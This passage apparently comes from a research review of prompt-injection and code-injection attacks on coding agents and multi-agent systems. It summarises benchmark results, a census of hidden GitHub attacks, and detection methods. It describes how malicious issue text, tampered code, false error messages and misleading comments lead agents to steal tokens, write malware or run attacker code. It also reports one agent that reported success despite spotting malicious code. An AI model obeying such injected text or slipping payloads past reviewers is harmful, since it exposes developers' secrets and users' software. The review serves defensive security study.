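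The zeros in the table don't rule out successful attacks. The researchers calculate that five failures in a row are compatible with an attack that succeeds up to 43% of the time, and a real attacker can try other wording. Isbarov and colleagues also changed the trigger in the Gemini workflows so that outside pull requests could reach the repository's secrets. They reported the flaws to the vendors before publication, so some of the attacks may no longer work.

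Their live tests also caught attacks that simulated tests missed. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which agents work with imitation tools, missed 10 of 14 attacks that succeeded on real platforms, and two other simulators missed all 14. Some of these attacks depended on stealing a credential that GitHub's standard download step leaves on the job's machine, which the simulators didn't include.

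### IssueTrojanBench: unsafe requests in issues

In *IssueTrojanBench*, Singh, Yang and Chen (2026) got very different results with attacks placed in issue text. They tested Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop with GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Developers run these tools themselves, rather than as agents in a GitHub job, but the attack still arrives through an issue.

To build the benchmark, the researchers turned six real issues from two Python projects, SymPy and requests, into 696 malicious versions covering four kinds of unsafe action. They delivered the malicious instructions in six ways, including issue comments and PDF files. According to Promptfoo's summary, *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*, the agents carried out the unsafe action in 2,776 of 4,176 runs, or 66.5%. A blog post about the study, *IssueTrojanBench: When Your Issue Tracker Becomes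 an Attack Vector* (2026), gives a rate of 79.2% for Codex Desktop, the highest of the three products.

Almost all refusals came from the models, and the agents' own safeguards added little. The GPT models were broadly vulnerable, while Sonnet 4.6 was more likely to block actions with serious consequences. The figure for Codex Desktop may therefore reflect OpenAI's models more than the product itself.

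GPT-5.4 resisted attacks in issue and pull request text in GitInject but was in the vulnerable group in Singh and colleagues' study. The difference in tasks probably explains much of this. A reviewer has no reason to publish a credential, so a request to do so stands out. An agent fixing an issue often has to install a package or change a setting, and some of the unsafe actions in that study were of this kind.

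The 66.5% rate comes from many variants of only six issues, all run with the same developer request, so it is a poor guide to how often an attack on an unfamiliar project would succeed. It also measures unsafe actions during the run. Some of those, such as adding a dependency, could end up in the software if someone merged the result, but others would affect only the developer's machine.

### Attacks that people have tried

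Nakibly and Babo searched about 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments, written between August 2025 and September 2026, for hidden text aimed at AI agents. They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. A single account owned eleven of the repositories involved and had posted the same bait in each, so there were fewer attackers than attacks.

The attackers chose their targets with some care. Twenty-four of the attacks addressed an agent that the project itself ran, most often a triage agent, and 19 were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. In nine attacks, the attacker named the agent's actual tools or output fields, which they must have looked up in the workflow file. Stealing secrets was the most common aim, with 19 attempts. In one of these, in July 2026, the attacker asked the agent that looks for duplicate issues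 in Google's Gemini CLI project to expose the job's GitHub token.

Most of the attacks were not very effective. When Nakibly and Babo replayed them offline against five models, the attacks succeeded against one small, fast model in 19% of cases. None worked after the researchers removed the hidden comments.

The census covers only text that GitHub hides from human readers. It would miss an instruction in a visible issue title, like the one Khan used in his test of Cline's workflow, and malicious bug reports like those Trad and colleagues wrote, whose text is fully visible. Hidden attacks on GitHub are rare and mostly crude, but nobody seems to have counted the visible ones.

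## Which arrangements of cooperating agents let injected code through

In some systems, one agent writes the code and others test or review it, much as a maintainer on GitHub might read an agent's patch before merging it. An attacker can put a malicious request in the requirements, take over one of the agents, or change the code as it passes between them. Extra agents help only if they recognise the payload and can keep it out of the final software.

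### Coder, tester and reviewer

Bowers and colleagues compared three arrangements. In the first, a coder receives a problem, and the coder's answer is the final output. In the second, a tester runs the coder's code against its own test cases. If the code fails, the coder tries again, for up to three rounds of testing. The third adds a reviewer, which has up to three rounds to approve the code before the tester runs it.

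The attacker adds a function written to read the machine's password file and send it to an outside address. The attacker adds it to a single answer from the coder in one-time tampering and to every answer in continued tampering.

In both cases, the attacker changes code that the coder has already written, so the attack always succeeds against a coder working alone. The experiment measures whether the agents that come after the coder remove the function or reject the code, not how readily a model obeys injected text.

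Bowers and colleagues ran the 164 HumanEval problems three times with each of three models and averaged the results. The models were GPT-4.1-mini and two open 7-billion-parameter models, Code Llama and Mistral. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1-mini.

| Arrangement | Tampering | Accuracy | Attack success | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | None | 94.72% | – | 164 |
| Coder | One-time | 94.31% | 100% | 164 |
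| Coder | Continued | 94.31% | 100% | 164 |
| Coder and tester | None | 95.93% | – | 347 |
| Coder and tester | One-time | 95.93% | 92.48% | 350 |
| Coder and tester | Continued | 97.15% | 100% | 350 |
| Coder, reviewer and tester | None | 95.33% | – | 529 |
| Coder, reviewer and tester | One-time | 95.73% | 1.42% | 847 |
| Coder, reviewer and tester | Continued | 95.53% | 6.71% | 1,153 |

Accuracy stayed between 94% and 97% throughout, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the attack. This is unsurprising because, in the version the paper prints, nothing calls the injected function and the library it needs is missing. The function therefore can't change a test result or steal a password. Trad and colleagues would not count such a payload, since they require a connection to running code.

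The reviewer made by far the biggest difference, although its prompt asked it to check only whether the code was correct. The researchers had still expected it to catch every injection, because the function is obviously malicious and the surrounding programs are very short.

### Why accurate code kept the injected function

With a tester but no reviewer, one-time tampering succeeded about as often as the model solved the problem.

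| Model | Accuracy with a tester, one-time tampering | One-time success, tester only | One-time success, reviewer and tester | Continued success, reviewer and tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama | 24.19% | 24.39% | 19.72% | 95.73% |
| Mistral | 30.28% | 27.44% | 21.54% | 95.12% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.93% | 92.48% | 1.42% | 6.71% |

The function probably stays in because the coder never rewrites code that passes the tester on the first try. If the code fails, the coder writes a new version, which the attacker cannot alter. This is an inference from the results. The paper's text says the opposite, that one-time tampering succeeds only if the code fails the first round of testing.

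The number of model calls supports the inference. If each round takes one call to the coder and one to the tester, 164 problems need at least 328 calls. GPT-4.1-mini made 350, enough for 11 extra rounds, and the function disappeared from about 12 solutions. Mistral made 570, enough for 121 extra rounds, and the function disappeared from 119 solutions. The same check doesn't work for Code Llama, because it made more than two calls per problem even when it worked alone.

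A tester therefore protects least when the coder is capable. The weaker models mostly dropped the injected function by accident, when they rewrote their own faulty code. SWExploit reports a similar pattern with better repair models.

Adding a reviewer hardly helped the two 7B models. Under continued tampering, their reviewers approved the malicious code about 95% of the time. The attack succeeded less often with one-time tampering, but its success rates were still fairly close to the models' accuracy, so failed tests probably led to the function's removal more often than the reviewer did.

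### What happens after a rejection

In continued tampering, the attacker adds the function to every version of the code, so the coder can't remove it by rewriting. The 6.71% success rate is for this attack, which Bowers and colleagues count as successful only if the reviewer approves the code in the last round of review.

GPT-4.1-mini's reviewer seems to have objected almost every time. Three rounds of writing and reviewing plus one test would take seven calls per problem, or 1,148 in total, which is close to the 1,153 the researchers recorded. The seventh call suggests that the code went to the tester even after a third rejection. The accuracy of 95.53% also suggests this, because the system must have produced working code for many problems where the reviewer had objected. That code would still have contained the function.

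So 6.71% is probably the share of problems on which the reviewer failed to object, and the share of outputs containing the function could be much higher. A real system would have to withhold the rejected code and alert someone. It would then be safe, but it would deliver almost nothing while the attacker had access.

The 1.42% for one-time tampering is more reassuring, because rewriting the code undoes the tampering. The system made 318 more calls than in a run without an attack, or about two per problem, which is roughly enough to rewrite and review nearly every solution once more.

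### A separate security agent

Bowers and colleagues then went back to the coder and tester and added a security agent at the end. This agent looks only for security problems and checks only the final output. For this test, they completed the malicious function so that it would run.

With GPT-4.1-mini, the basic attack never got past the security agent, which also accepted 99.19% of clean code. The agent adds one call per problem, which would bring the total to about 514. The reviewer arrangement needs 529 calls without an attack, so the security agent saves calls mainly during an attack, when the reviewer keeps sending code back.

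Mistral's results are the most informative because the model could evidently recognise the function, but did so reliably only when its instructions were about security. As a reviewer asked about correctness, it approved about 95% of the code under continued tampering. As a security agent, it stopped the basic attack every time and accepted 99.39% of clean code. Even as a security agent, Code Llama missed the attack in 63.21% of cases and rejected more than a quarter of the clean solutions.

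The perfect scores come from an easy test. The researchers inserted the same function into every solution, so the 164 problems are closer to one attack repeated than to 164 different attacks. HumanEval solutions also have no reason to read system files or contact a server, whereas real programs often do both. Realistic patches, such as those in Przymus and colleagues' study, are harder for LLM judges to assess.

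The security agent also has to read text the attacker wrote. Misleading text inside the injected code raised the attack's success rate against the GPT-4.1-mini security agent from 0% to 71.95%.

### Malicious requirements and malicious agents

An attack that changes finished code can't show whether a team of agents would write the payload itself. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadows in the Code*, tested this with an attack they call IMBIA, for "Implicit Malicious Behavior Injection Attack". They put the malicious request in text that the agents read, in one of two places:

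- **Malicious requirements.** The attacker adds the request after an ordinary order for software, such as a calculator for body mass index. All the agents are honest.
- **Malicious agents.** The user is honest, but one or more agents have the request in their profile, the standing description of their role.

Wang and colleagues call the first case a "malicious user", meaning someone who wants harmful software to give to other people. The agents would receive the same text if a stranger had added it to a requirements document. However, the request is fairly explicit, since it describes the harmful behaviour and how to program it, whereas a malicious bug report in SWEADV presents the payload as part of a repair.

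The researchers combined 40 software orders with 12 malicious behaviours to make 480 cases. The behaviours came from five families of malware and included recording what the user types, forcing advertisements on the user, and encrypting files for ransom.

The three systems tested all ran GPT-4o-mini. ChatDev and MetaGPT pass work through fixed stages of design, coding and testing. AgentVerse recruits agents to suit the task, and they discuss the work in repeated rounds.

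An attack counted as successful if the finished software could carry out the malicious behaviour. Software quality did not drop noticeably under attack, but the quality score reflects whether the program is complete, runs and resembles what was requested. It does not include functional tests like SWE-bench's.

In the table, the rates with the defence are calculated from the published reductions.

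| System | Malicious requirements | With the defence | Malicious agents | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | 93% | 20% | 71% | 26% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 5% | 84% | 77% |
| AgentVerse | 71% | 22% | 45% | 3% |

These rates do measure how often agents obeyed injected text. Honest testers and reviewers in the same systems often failed to stop the resulting malware, though nobody had asked them to look for it.

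Wang and colleagues also ran the malicious requirements through ChatDev with other models and concluded that more advanced models are usually more vulnerable. Among the Llama 3.1 models, the success rate rose from 42.3% with 8 billion parameters to 69.2% with 70 billion and 78.3% with 405 billion. The smallest model refused or produced harmless software in only 9.6% of cases. The attack failed in another 48% or so, presumably because the model tried to write the malicious part but couldn't, so its low success rate reflects a lack of skill more than caution. Size and capability don't fully explain the results, since GPT-4o-mini had the highest success rate, at 92.9%, compared with 81.1% for OpenAI's more capable o3.

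### Who receives the request

MetaGPT gives the user's request only to its first agent, and the later agents work from what earlier ones have written. ChatDev and AgentVerse pass the request to every agent. Wang and colleagues think this difference explains why MetaGPT resisted malicious requirements best. A malicious requirement reaches MetaGPT's later agents only if the first agent includes it in its plan, and the agent that writes the code may never see the attacker's own words.

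When the researchers gave defensive instructions to only some of MetaGPT's agents, protecting the design agents worked best, which also fits this explanation. The most important agents to protect were the testers in ChatDev and the coders in AgentVerse. However, the three systems differ in many ways, and the researchers did not rerun MetaGPT with the order sent to every agent, so the effect of routing is plausible but unproven.

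Any protection from routing disappears when the malicious request is in an agent's own profile. In that case, MetaGPT was the most vulnerable of the three systems, with an attack success rate of 84%. AgentVerse was the least vulnerable, at 45%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its group discussions, where a single agent can't control a whole stage of the work.

The attacks' success also depended on which stage the malicious agents worked at. The researchers tried seven combinations of compromised stages, and the table gives the rates for the most effective one in each system. Malicious design agents on their own almost never succeeded in ChatDev, and in MetaGPT they succeeded less often than malicious coders or testers. The most effective single group was malicious coders in MetaGPT and AgentVerse, and malicious testers in ChatDev.

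The ChatDev result is less odd given that ChatDev's testing stage includes a programmer. A "tester" can therefore probably change the code after all the other agents have finished with it.

Compromising every agent was never the most effective attack. In ChatDev, compromising only the testers worked better than compromising both the coders and the testers. Wang and colleagues suggest that a tester that finds malicious code from an earlier stage may become more cautious because the accumulated material triggers the model's safety training.

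### Prompts that forbid malicious behaviour

The Adv-IMBIA defence is a prompt with five rules, including that the software must not send private data elsewhere or copy itself into other files. An agent that finds code breaking a rule must point it out and remove it, or stop. The researchers put the prompt in the honest agents' profiles to defend against malicious requirements, but could only add it to the user's order when defending against malicious agents.

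They report that the defence cut success rates by 73%, 40% and 49% for malicious requirements, and by 45%, 7% and 42% for malicious agents, in the order of the table. These figures are almost certainly percentage points. If the 49% for AgentVerse were a relative cut, the attack would still succeed in 36% of cases. Since rejections in AgentVerse rose by 65 points, successes and rejections would then total more than 100%.

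The defence worked well in five of the six comparisons but failed in MetaGPT when the agents were malicious. The routing may explain this failure, because if only the first agent receives the order, a malicious coder further along never reads the rules sent with it. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The other five results probably overstate how well the defence works, because its rules closely match the 12 behaviours in the experiment. A payload that weakened a password hash, as in SWEADV, would break none of the rules. For malicious requirements, the defended rates also come from the best of seven ways of distributing the prompt among the agents, which a developer would have to find by trial.

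None of the study's six measures shows how well the systems build ordinary software with the prompt in place. Agents might refuse to write a program that legitimately emails its user's data, for example, because it would break the first rule.

The success rates also depend on GPT-4o, which graded the software by reading its code. On 407 programs, it agreed with human evaluators 86.34% of the time on average, ranging from 75.76% to 97.20% depending on the behaviour. ChatDev, running on GPT-3.5, wrote all 407 programs under malicious requirements, so the check doesn't cover the other two systems or the other scenario. Errors of this size can hardly explain the gap between 93% and 45%, but they make smaller differences, such as the seven points in MetaGPT, less certain.

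### Agents that introduce bugs

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier, related study of how much a faulty agent damages a team's results. The researchers either rewrote an agent's profile so that the agent made subtle mistakes or put mistakes directly into its messages. The second method resembles the tampering in Bowers and colleagues' experiment.

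The paper tested six systems with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation. Performance fell by 23.7% in linear systems, where each agent hands its work to the next. It fell by 10.5% in flat systems, where all the agents talk to each other, and by 5.5% in hierarchical ones, where a higher-level agent sees several answers to the same problem. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for hierarchical systems, of 9.2% and 12.1%, but still describes them as the most resilient. Programming had the largest drop of the four tasks, at 22.6%.

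These numbers measure lost accuracy, so they can't be read as rates of successful code injection. Testing can reveal the wrong answers that a faulty agent's code gives, but an injected payload leaves the answers right. In Bowers and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy hardly changed, even when every solution contained the malicious function.

Huang and colleagues also tried two remedies. One told every agent that it could challenge the others' work, and the other added an inspector that checked and corrected each message. In a linear programming system called Self-collaboration, a faulty profile reduced accuracy from 76.2% to 43.3%, and the two remedies together raised it to 75.0%. The paper's claim to have recovered up to 96.4% of the loss comes from this result. Comments in the code could also mislead the agents, because all six systems tended to trust a comment over the code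 it described. Bowers and colleagues later found the same weakness in their security agent.

In the two systems where Huang and colleagues compared roles, a faulty agent that handed out tasks did more harm than a faulty one that wrote the code. This seems to contradict IMBIA, where malicious design agents achieved little. The different goals probably explain the discrepancy. A vague or mistaken instruction at the start is enough to spoil a program, but a particular payload has to pass intact through every later stage to reach the code.

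### Is a chain of agents inherently weak?

McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* that the linear systems in Huang and colleagues' study were also at a disadvantage because no agent after the coder could correct its mistakes. They rebuilt a linear version of MetaGPT in which a malicious engineer inserted subtle bugs and a quality checker wrote a report that had no effect on the code. They then let the checker pass its report to a final agent, the fixer, which could edit the code.

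The researchers tested ten open models from the Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3 families on HumanEval. With the largest Qwen model (27 billion parameters), the malicious engineer reduced accuracy from 97.56% to 43.90%. With the checker and fixer, accuracy was 96.95%, 0.61 points below the result with an honest engineer. The largest Gemma model's accuracy fell by 23.78 points without a fixer and 2.44 points with one.

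Without a fixer, larger models generally did more damage, and McAllister and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at carrying out malicious instructions. But the instructions presented the bugs as an exercise for testing the quality checkers, so a model that complied may have treated the request as harmless. The result is therefore better evidence of skill at writing subtle bugs than of willingness to cause harm.

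The fixer's success is good evidence that a chain of agents can work if the last one can repair the code. It is weaker evidence that such a chain would work against hidden payloads, because the checker looked for wrong answers in short functions and had example cases to compare against. Like Huang and colleagues, McAllister and colleagues measured only accuracy, so they would have counted code with a dormant backdoor as a success.

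Models with at least 9 billion parameters produced 19 solutions that were still broken after the final stage. The checker approved the bug in seven of them. In 11, it raised an issue but the fixer's version still failed. In the last one, the checker described the bug correctly, but the surrounding program skipped the fixer because it searched the report for the phrase that meant "no issues" and found it in a piece of advice. An attacker might be able to cause such an error on purpose, although nobody tested this.

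### Agents that misdirect each other

In all these experiments, the order in which agents acted was largely fixed or followed from their roles. In some other systems, an agent called an orchestrator decides at each step which other agent should act. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) showed that an attacker can influence these decisions.

In this attack, a user asks the system to open a web page or a file. The page or file contains a false error message saying that its contents can be read only by running them. The agent that opened it reports the error, and the orchestrator treats this as a reliable report from a trusted agent and tells another agent to run the attacker's program. Security engineers call the misled agent a "confused deputy" because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none.

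Triedman and colleagues tested three frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and smaller versions of both. A malicious web page got the system to run the attacker's code in 45–64% of attempts, depending on the framework and orchestrator. The table that reports these figures also lists rates for individual models, and simple averages of those are somewhat higher, at about 49–77%. Standard prompt injections almost never worked on the same systems.

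The researchers regard this as a new kind of attack because it targets the coordination between agents. It is still indirect prompt injection in the broad sense, but the planted text looks like a status report, which an orchestrator has to act on to do its job.

The attack runs commands on the user's machine and doesn't put code into software that the agents produce. The researchers used models from 2024 and tested no defences. The failures they describe are still relevant to code injection. In several runs with CrewAI, the coding agent recognised that the program was malicious and wrote a warning next to the code, but it reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the program. In a run with AutoGen, the coder refused to write malicious code, so another agent wrote some, and a third agent ran it.

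One agent's refusal doesn't protect a system if the other agents can work around it. A team of coding agents could fail this way if the reviewer objected only in a comment and the next agent checked only for a message that the review was complete.

### Where the results agree

The experiments agree most clearly that a check should come after the last agent that can change the code, and that code should ship only if it passes. McAllister and colleagues' quality checker made no difference until another agent could act on its report. In IMBIA, malicious agents were most effective in the stages that write or edit the final code. The security agent in Bowers and colleagues' study came last, but they assumed that the attacker could not alter the code after it had passed. In practice, something like a digital signature would have to guarantee that.

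They also agree that functional tests are a poor defence against a payload that leaves the results unchanged, as SWEADV shows for single agents. A tester can still help against one-time tampering, but only when the original code is wrong. Explicit instructions about security help more. Mistral went from approving nearly all the malicious code to catching all of it, and most of the systems in IMBIA became much safer once a prompt listed the forbidden behaviours. In both cases, the payloads were easy to describe in advance.

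The evidence about overall structure is less consistent. Hierarchical systems coped best with faulty agents in Huang and colleagues' study, but when McAllister and colleagues added a fixer to a chain, it did nearly as well as an honest team. MetaGPT was the safest system in one IMBIA scenario and the most vulnerable in the other. A developer probably gains more from a good final check than from choosing a particular structure.

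It is also unclear how much of the danger comes from using several agents. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and warn that a failure in such a system doesn't prove that interaction between the agents caused it. To show that, researchers would have to remove the interaction and see whether the failure remains. Wang and colleagues did not report how a single agent would respond to the same malicious requirements, so we can't tell from their rates whether the extra agents made things better or worse.

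According to the review, attacks that do depend on interaction between agents have a common cause. As agents pass work along, they lose information about a request's source, purpose and intended scope. A false error message looks like another agent's report by the time it reaches an orchestrator, and a malicious requirement can reach the coder as part of the plan. A final checker that received the user's original request could at least check whether each part of the code serves that request. This would not help when the attacker wrote the request, as with a malicious bug report.

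The reviewer may also share the coder's weaknesses. In the experiments by Bowers and colleagues and by McAllister and colleagues, the same model wrote and checked the code. Text that persuades a model to write a payload might also persuade it to approve one. A reviewer based on a different model might be harder to fool, but neither study tested that arrangement.

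## Checking issues and patches for injected code

A project can check for injected code by screening the issue before the agent starts, examining the patch before it ships, or comparing the two. Trad and colleagues tried each of these on SWEADV, their benchmark of malicious bug reports. They used two static analysis tools, Semgrep and Bandit, and four LLM judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-R and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

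| Check | What it examines | Average accuracy | Average F1 | Malicious cases caught (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge with guidance | Issue | 62.3% | 70.9% | about 55% |
| Static analysis | Patch | 39.4% | 37.0% | about 24% |
| LLM judge | Patch and static warnings | 55.4% | 61.8% | about 45% |
| LLM judge, combined | Issue, patch and static warnings | 65.9% | 72.4% | about 58% |
| Best combined judge (Sonnet 4.6) | Issue, patch and static warnings | 75.8% | 82.3% | about 70% |

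The last column is an estimate from the published scores. It is the easiest to interpret, because accuracy and F1 both depend on how many of the test cases are malicious.

### What accuracy and F1 measure

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. F1 leaves out the clean cases that a detector correctly lets through. If a detector catches C malicious cases, misses M and raises A false alarms, then

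- F1 = 2C / (2C + M + A).

Chen and colleagues tried a harmful-content detector on SWExploit. Its F1 was zero, but its accuracy was still 50–52% because half of the issues were clean and the detector did not flag them.

SWEADV has the opposite problem, because most of its test cases seem to be malicious. Trad and colleagues don't state how many clean cases they used, but their scores for the issue judges fit a set of 750 malicious issues and the 150 originals. A program that flagged every issue would have an accuracy of 83% and an F1 of 91%, better than any of the judges. The patch scores fit a set with about four malicious patches for every clean one. Flagging every patch would give an accuracy of about 80% and an F1 of about 89%, also better than the best combined judge.

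The patch judges raised few false alarms, flagging roughly 3–10% of clean patches by the same estimate, whereas a coin toss would flag half. This makes them more useful than Trad and colleagues suggest when they call the judges' 55.4% detection rate only slightly better than a 50-50 chance.

The mix of malicious and harmless patches in a test set can also change a detector's accuracy when it catches a similar share of the malicious ones. Semgrep's accuracy was 64.4% on patches produced by the older SWExploit attack and 49.5% on SWEADV's, yet it caught slightly more than a third of the malicious patches in both sets. Its accuracy was lower on SWEADV's set mainly because a larger share of those patches were malicious, and Semgrep missed most malicious patches.

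### Screening the issue

A judge that reads only the issue can stop an attack before the agent spends any money or runs anything, but it has to predict what code the agent will write.

Trad and colleagues gave the judges two kinds of prompt. One was a simple request for a verdict. The other, a guided version, listed warning signs such as invented programming interfaces, weaker validation, behaviour hidden behind a configuration setting and text that seemed to manipulate the agent. In both, they told the judges to flag an issue only if these signs could plausibly lead to a harmful repair, not just because the report was vague or wrong.

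Guidance raised average accuracy from 44.5% to 62.3%. The share of malicious issues that Sonnet 4.6 caught rose from about 27% to 60%, with about three false alarms among the 150 clean issues. Denial-of-service requests remained the hardest to recognise. GPT-4o's F1 score on them was below 10% even with guidance, probably because a slow check on user input looks like ordinary validation.

### Scanning the patch

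Static analysis examines code that has already been written, and its rules work best when a single call reveals the danger. Semgrep did better on command execution and unsafe deserialization, where the code calls a function that security tools already treat as risky. It did worse on path traversal and denial of service. Writing a file, for example, is normal and becomes dangerous only if an outsider can choose the location. Weak hashing fell in between, since some programs legitimately use an old hash for compatibility.

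Semgrep flagged 31.6–39.6% of the successful malicious patches, depending on which model wrote them, about three times as many as Bandit. Judging by the scores, both tools raised few, if any, false alarms, partly because the clean patches were ordinary bug fixes, which rarely do anything a security rule covers.

Scanners raise more false alarms on code that has legitimate reasons to perform risky operations. On the security-related tasks that Bai and colleagues studied, automatic screening flagged 252 patches that had passed the functional checks, and manual review dismissed 82 of them. Some of the dismissed warnings were about test code that would never ship, and others were about risky calls that the program already protected.

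### Asking a model about the patch

The patch judges in SWEADV received the static scanners' warnings along with the code. They did better than the scanners on path traversal and denial of service, but worse on command execution and deserialization. In some cases, a judge apparently received a correct warning and still labeled the patch benign. A project that uses both checks should therefore probably review any patch the scanner flags, even if the judge labels it benign.

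The combined judge was also given the issue, so it could compare the requested repair with the code the agent had written. This helped Sonnet 4.6 most, with accuracy of 75.8% on both together, compared with 66.0% on issues alone and 55.2% on patches alone. GPT-4o's accuracy was lower with both (54.6%) than on issues alone (61.1%). These scores come from slightly different sets of cases, but they show that extra evidence doesn't help every model.

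Trad and colleagues' best combined judge probably missed about 30% of the malicious requests. They say it missed almost 25%, but that figure is its error rate on all test cases. Its miss rate is probably higher because about four in five test cases were malicious and most of the errors were misses.

### Why the judges missed attacks

To find out why a combined judge missed attacks, Trad and colleagues sampled 600 that it had classified as benign and sorted them by the reason it gave.

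| Judge's reason for passing the attack | Cases |
|---|---|
| The harmful code was part of a legitimate bug fix or feature | 359 |
| The issue stated no malicious intent | 161 |
| The code served security, auditing or compatibility | 21 |
| The code was bad engineering, not an attack | 19 |
| The patch or scanner evidence was too weak | 18 |
| The code was a hook or part of the testing or build infrastructure | 17 |
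| The case was ambiguous | 5 |

In one of the 359 cases, the issue was a request for an option to skip certain checks. The patch added the option, but it also added code that searched the program's environment for secrets and wrote a hash of each one to disk. The judge accepted the feature request and overlooked that skipping checks has nothing to do with hashing secrets.

The 161 cases suggest that "Is this malicious?" is a poor question for a judge, because an attacker has no reason to reveal a bad motive. The judge could instead ask whether the repair needs each new piece of code and what an outsider could do with it. The guided prompt already moved in this direction, so better wording may not solve the problem. Many honest feature requests also ask for code that a bug fix wouldn't need.

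The counts are a rough guide to the causes. The sample includes ten misses for each combination of judge, repair model and payload, so weak judges count as much as strong ones. GPT-5.4 sorted the cases and was right in 95.4% of those checked by hand. A judge's written reason may also differ from what led to its verdict.

### Near-perfect detection of an older attack

With the same combined method, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 98.1% accuracy on the SWExploit attacks, compared with 75.8% on SWEADV. Unlike Semgrep's drop, this one reflects a real decline in detection, because the share of malicious patches caught also fell, from nearly all to about 70%.

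The issue text seems to have made the older attacks easier to detect. Sonnet 4.6 scored 98.5% when it read only those issues and 71.4% when it read only the patches. Most of the issues were the reconstructed ones, to which Trad and colleagues had added a block of instructions for the payload that may have been easy to spot, so the result doesn't show that SWExploit's own issues are this easy to detect. Chen and colleagues got much weaker detection results on SWExploit's own issues with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

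A detector's score on one attack mainly shows how well it recognises that attack's style. The Sonnet 4.6 detector missed about one attack in fifty on the older set, but nearly one in three on the next. Bowers and colleagues' security agent failed in a similar way, stopping one obvious function every time until the function included misleading text.

Even SWEADV may overstate how well the judges perform, because its issues were not selected to also fool a detector. An attacker who tested each draft on a judge first would probably get more of them past it.

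### How rare attacks change the result

Most issues on a real project are clean, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a detector catches 70% of malicious issues and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. One column shows the results for a mix like SWEADV's, and the other shows them for 10,000 issues, of which 10 are malicious.

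| | Mix like SWEADV's | 10,000 issues |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious and clean issues | 750 and 150 | 10 and 9,990 |
| Malicious issues caught | 525 | 7 |
| Malicious issues missed | 225 | 3 |
| False alarms | 3 | about 200 |
| Accuracy | 74.7% | 98.0% |
| F1 | 82.2% | 6.5% |
| Share of alarms that are real | 99.4% | 3.4% |

Both columns show the same detector. In the first, its scores are close to those of the best combined judge. In the second, 97% of its alarms are false, and its 98.0% accuracy is no reason to use it, because a detector that never flagged anything would score 99.9%.

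Catching all 10 attacks instead of seven would hardly make the alarms more reliable, since only 10 of about 210 would be real. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would leave about 17 alarms, 7 of them real. A person could reasonably check 17 issues, and perhaps even the 207 flagged at the 2% rate. But at that rate, a project that automatically rejected flagged issues would turn away about 200 honest reports to stop seven attacks.

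SWEADV is too small to show where a real detector would fall in this range. Three false alarms among 150 clean issues are consistent with a true rate from about 0.4% to 6%, or between 40 and 600 false alarms in the example. The clean issues were also ordinary bugs, and legitimate requests that involve passwords, file access or shell commands would probably cause more false alarms.

Ten malicious issues in 10,000 may also be far too many, judging by how rarely Nakibly and Babo found hidden attacks on GitHub.

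### Attacking the new code

A judge that reads code has to imagine what will happen when it runs. Le and colleagues built FALCON to find out by running it. The system attacks the code an agent has just changed and sends any successful attack back to the agent as a bug to fix:

1. A model receives the task description, the patch and a changed function, method or class. It writes 5 to 10 probes, which are short scripts that call this code with hostile input or in a hostile environment.
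2. A checking program discards probes that would give misleading evidence, for example by replacing the code under test or by performing the dangerous operation themselves.
3. The other probes run in a sandbox that records the inputs, results and side effects.
4. Fixed rules search each record for crashes and 21 kinds of violation, such as a planted secret appearing in the output. A model judges the unclear cases from the record and the task description, without seeing the code.
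5. If there is a violation, the coding agent gets the input, the record and an explanation, and revises its patch. This can happen up to five times.

Without the checks in step 2, a probe could make safe code look vulnerable. The checks rejected 11.39% of 24,515 probes on SusVibes, the benchmark of feature requests with known security pitfalls.

FALCON produced modest gains there. The table gives averages over SWE-agent, OpenCode and Claude Code.

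| Model | Working | Working, with FALCON | Working and secure | Working and secure, with FALCON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 44.09% | 46.59% | 12.36% | 17.20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.82% | 70.97% | 20.25% | 25.27% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 62.54% | 63.62% | 19.00% | 22.22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81.90% | 82.61% | 20.79% | 24.91% |

For GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, the share of tasks with a working and secure solution rose from 28.49% to 32.80%, a gain of eight tasks out of 186. About two-thirds of its working features were still insecure.

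The gains were much larger on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 short, security-sensitive tasks. Le and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini revise its code over five rounds with different kinds of feedback, then scored the results with tests the model never saw. With FALCON, the share of solutions that were both working and secure rose from 61.34% to 86.55%. Warnings from CodeQL raised it by 6.7 points. When the feedback came from an LLM judge that read the source code, the judge's approval rate rose by 16 points, but results on the hidden tests did not improve.

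A project that lets an agent resubmit its patch until a judge approves it could have the same problem. A malicious issue would be in the agent's prompt during every revision, and the agent may find a version that the judge accepts.

Le and colleagues also compared judging code from its source with judging it from records of what it did when run. From source code, GPT-5.2 flagged 72% of insecure cases but also 50% of secure ones. From the execution records, it flagged 99.8% of insecure cases and 24% of secure ones. Combining GPT-5.2 with FALCON's rules kept detection at 99.8% and reduced false alarms to 2.7%. The comparison used CWEval's test inputs, so it measures how well each method recognises a violation once the right input has triggered it. It doesn't measure how well FALCON finds that input, and a pass from FALCON means only that none of its probes succeeded.

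### Would FALCON find an injected payload?

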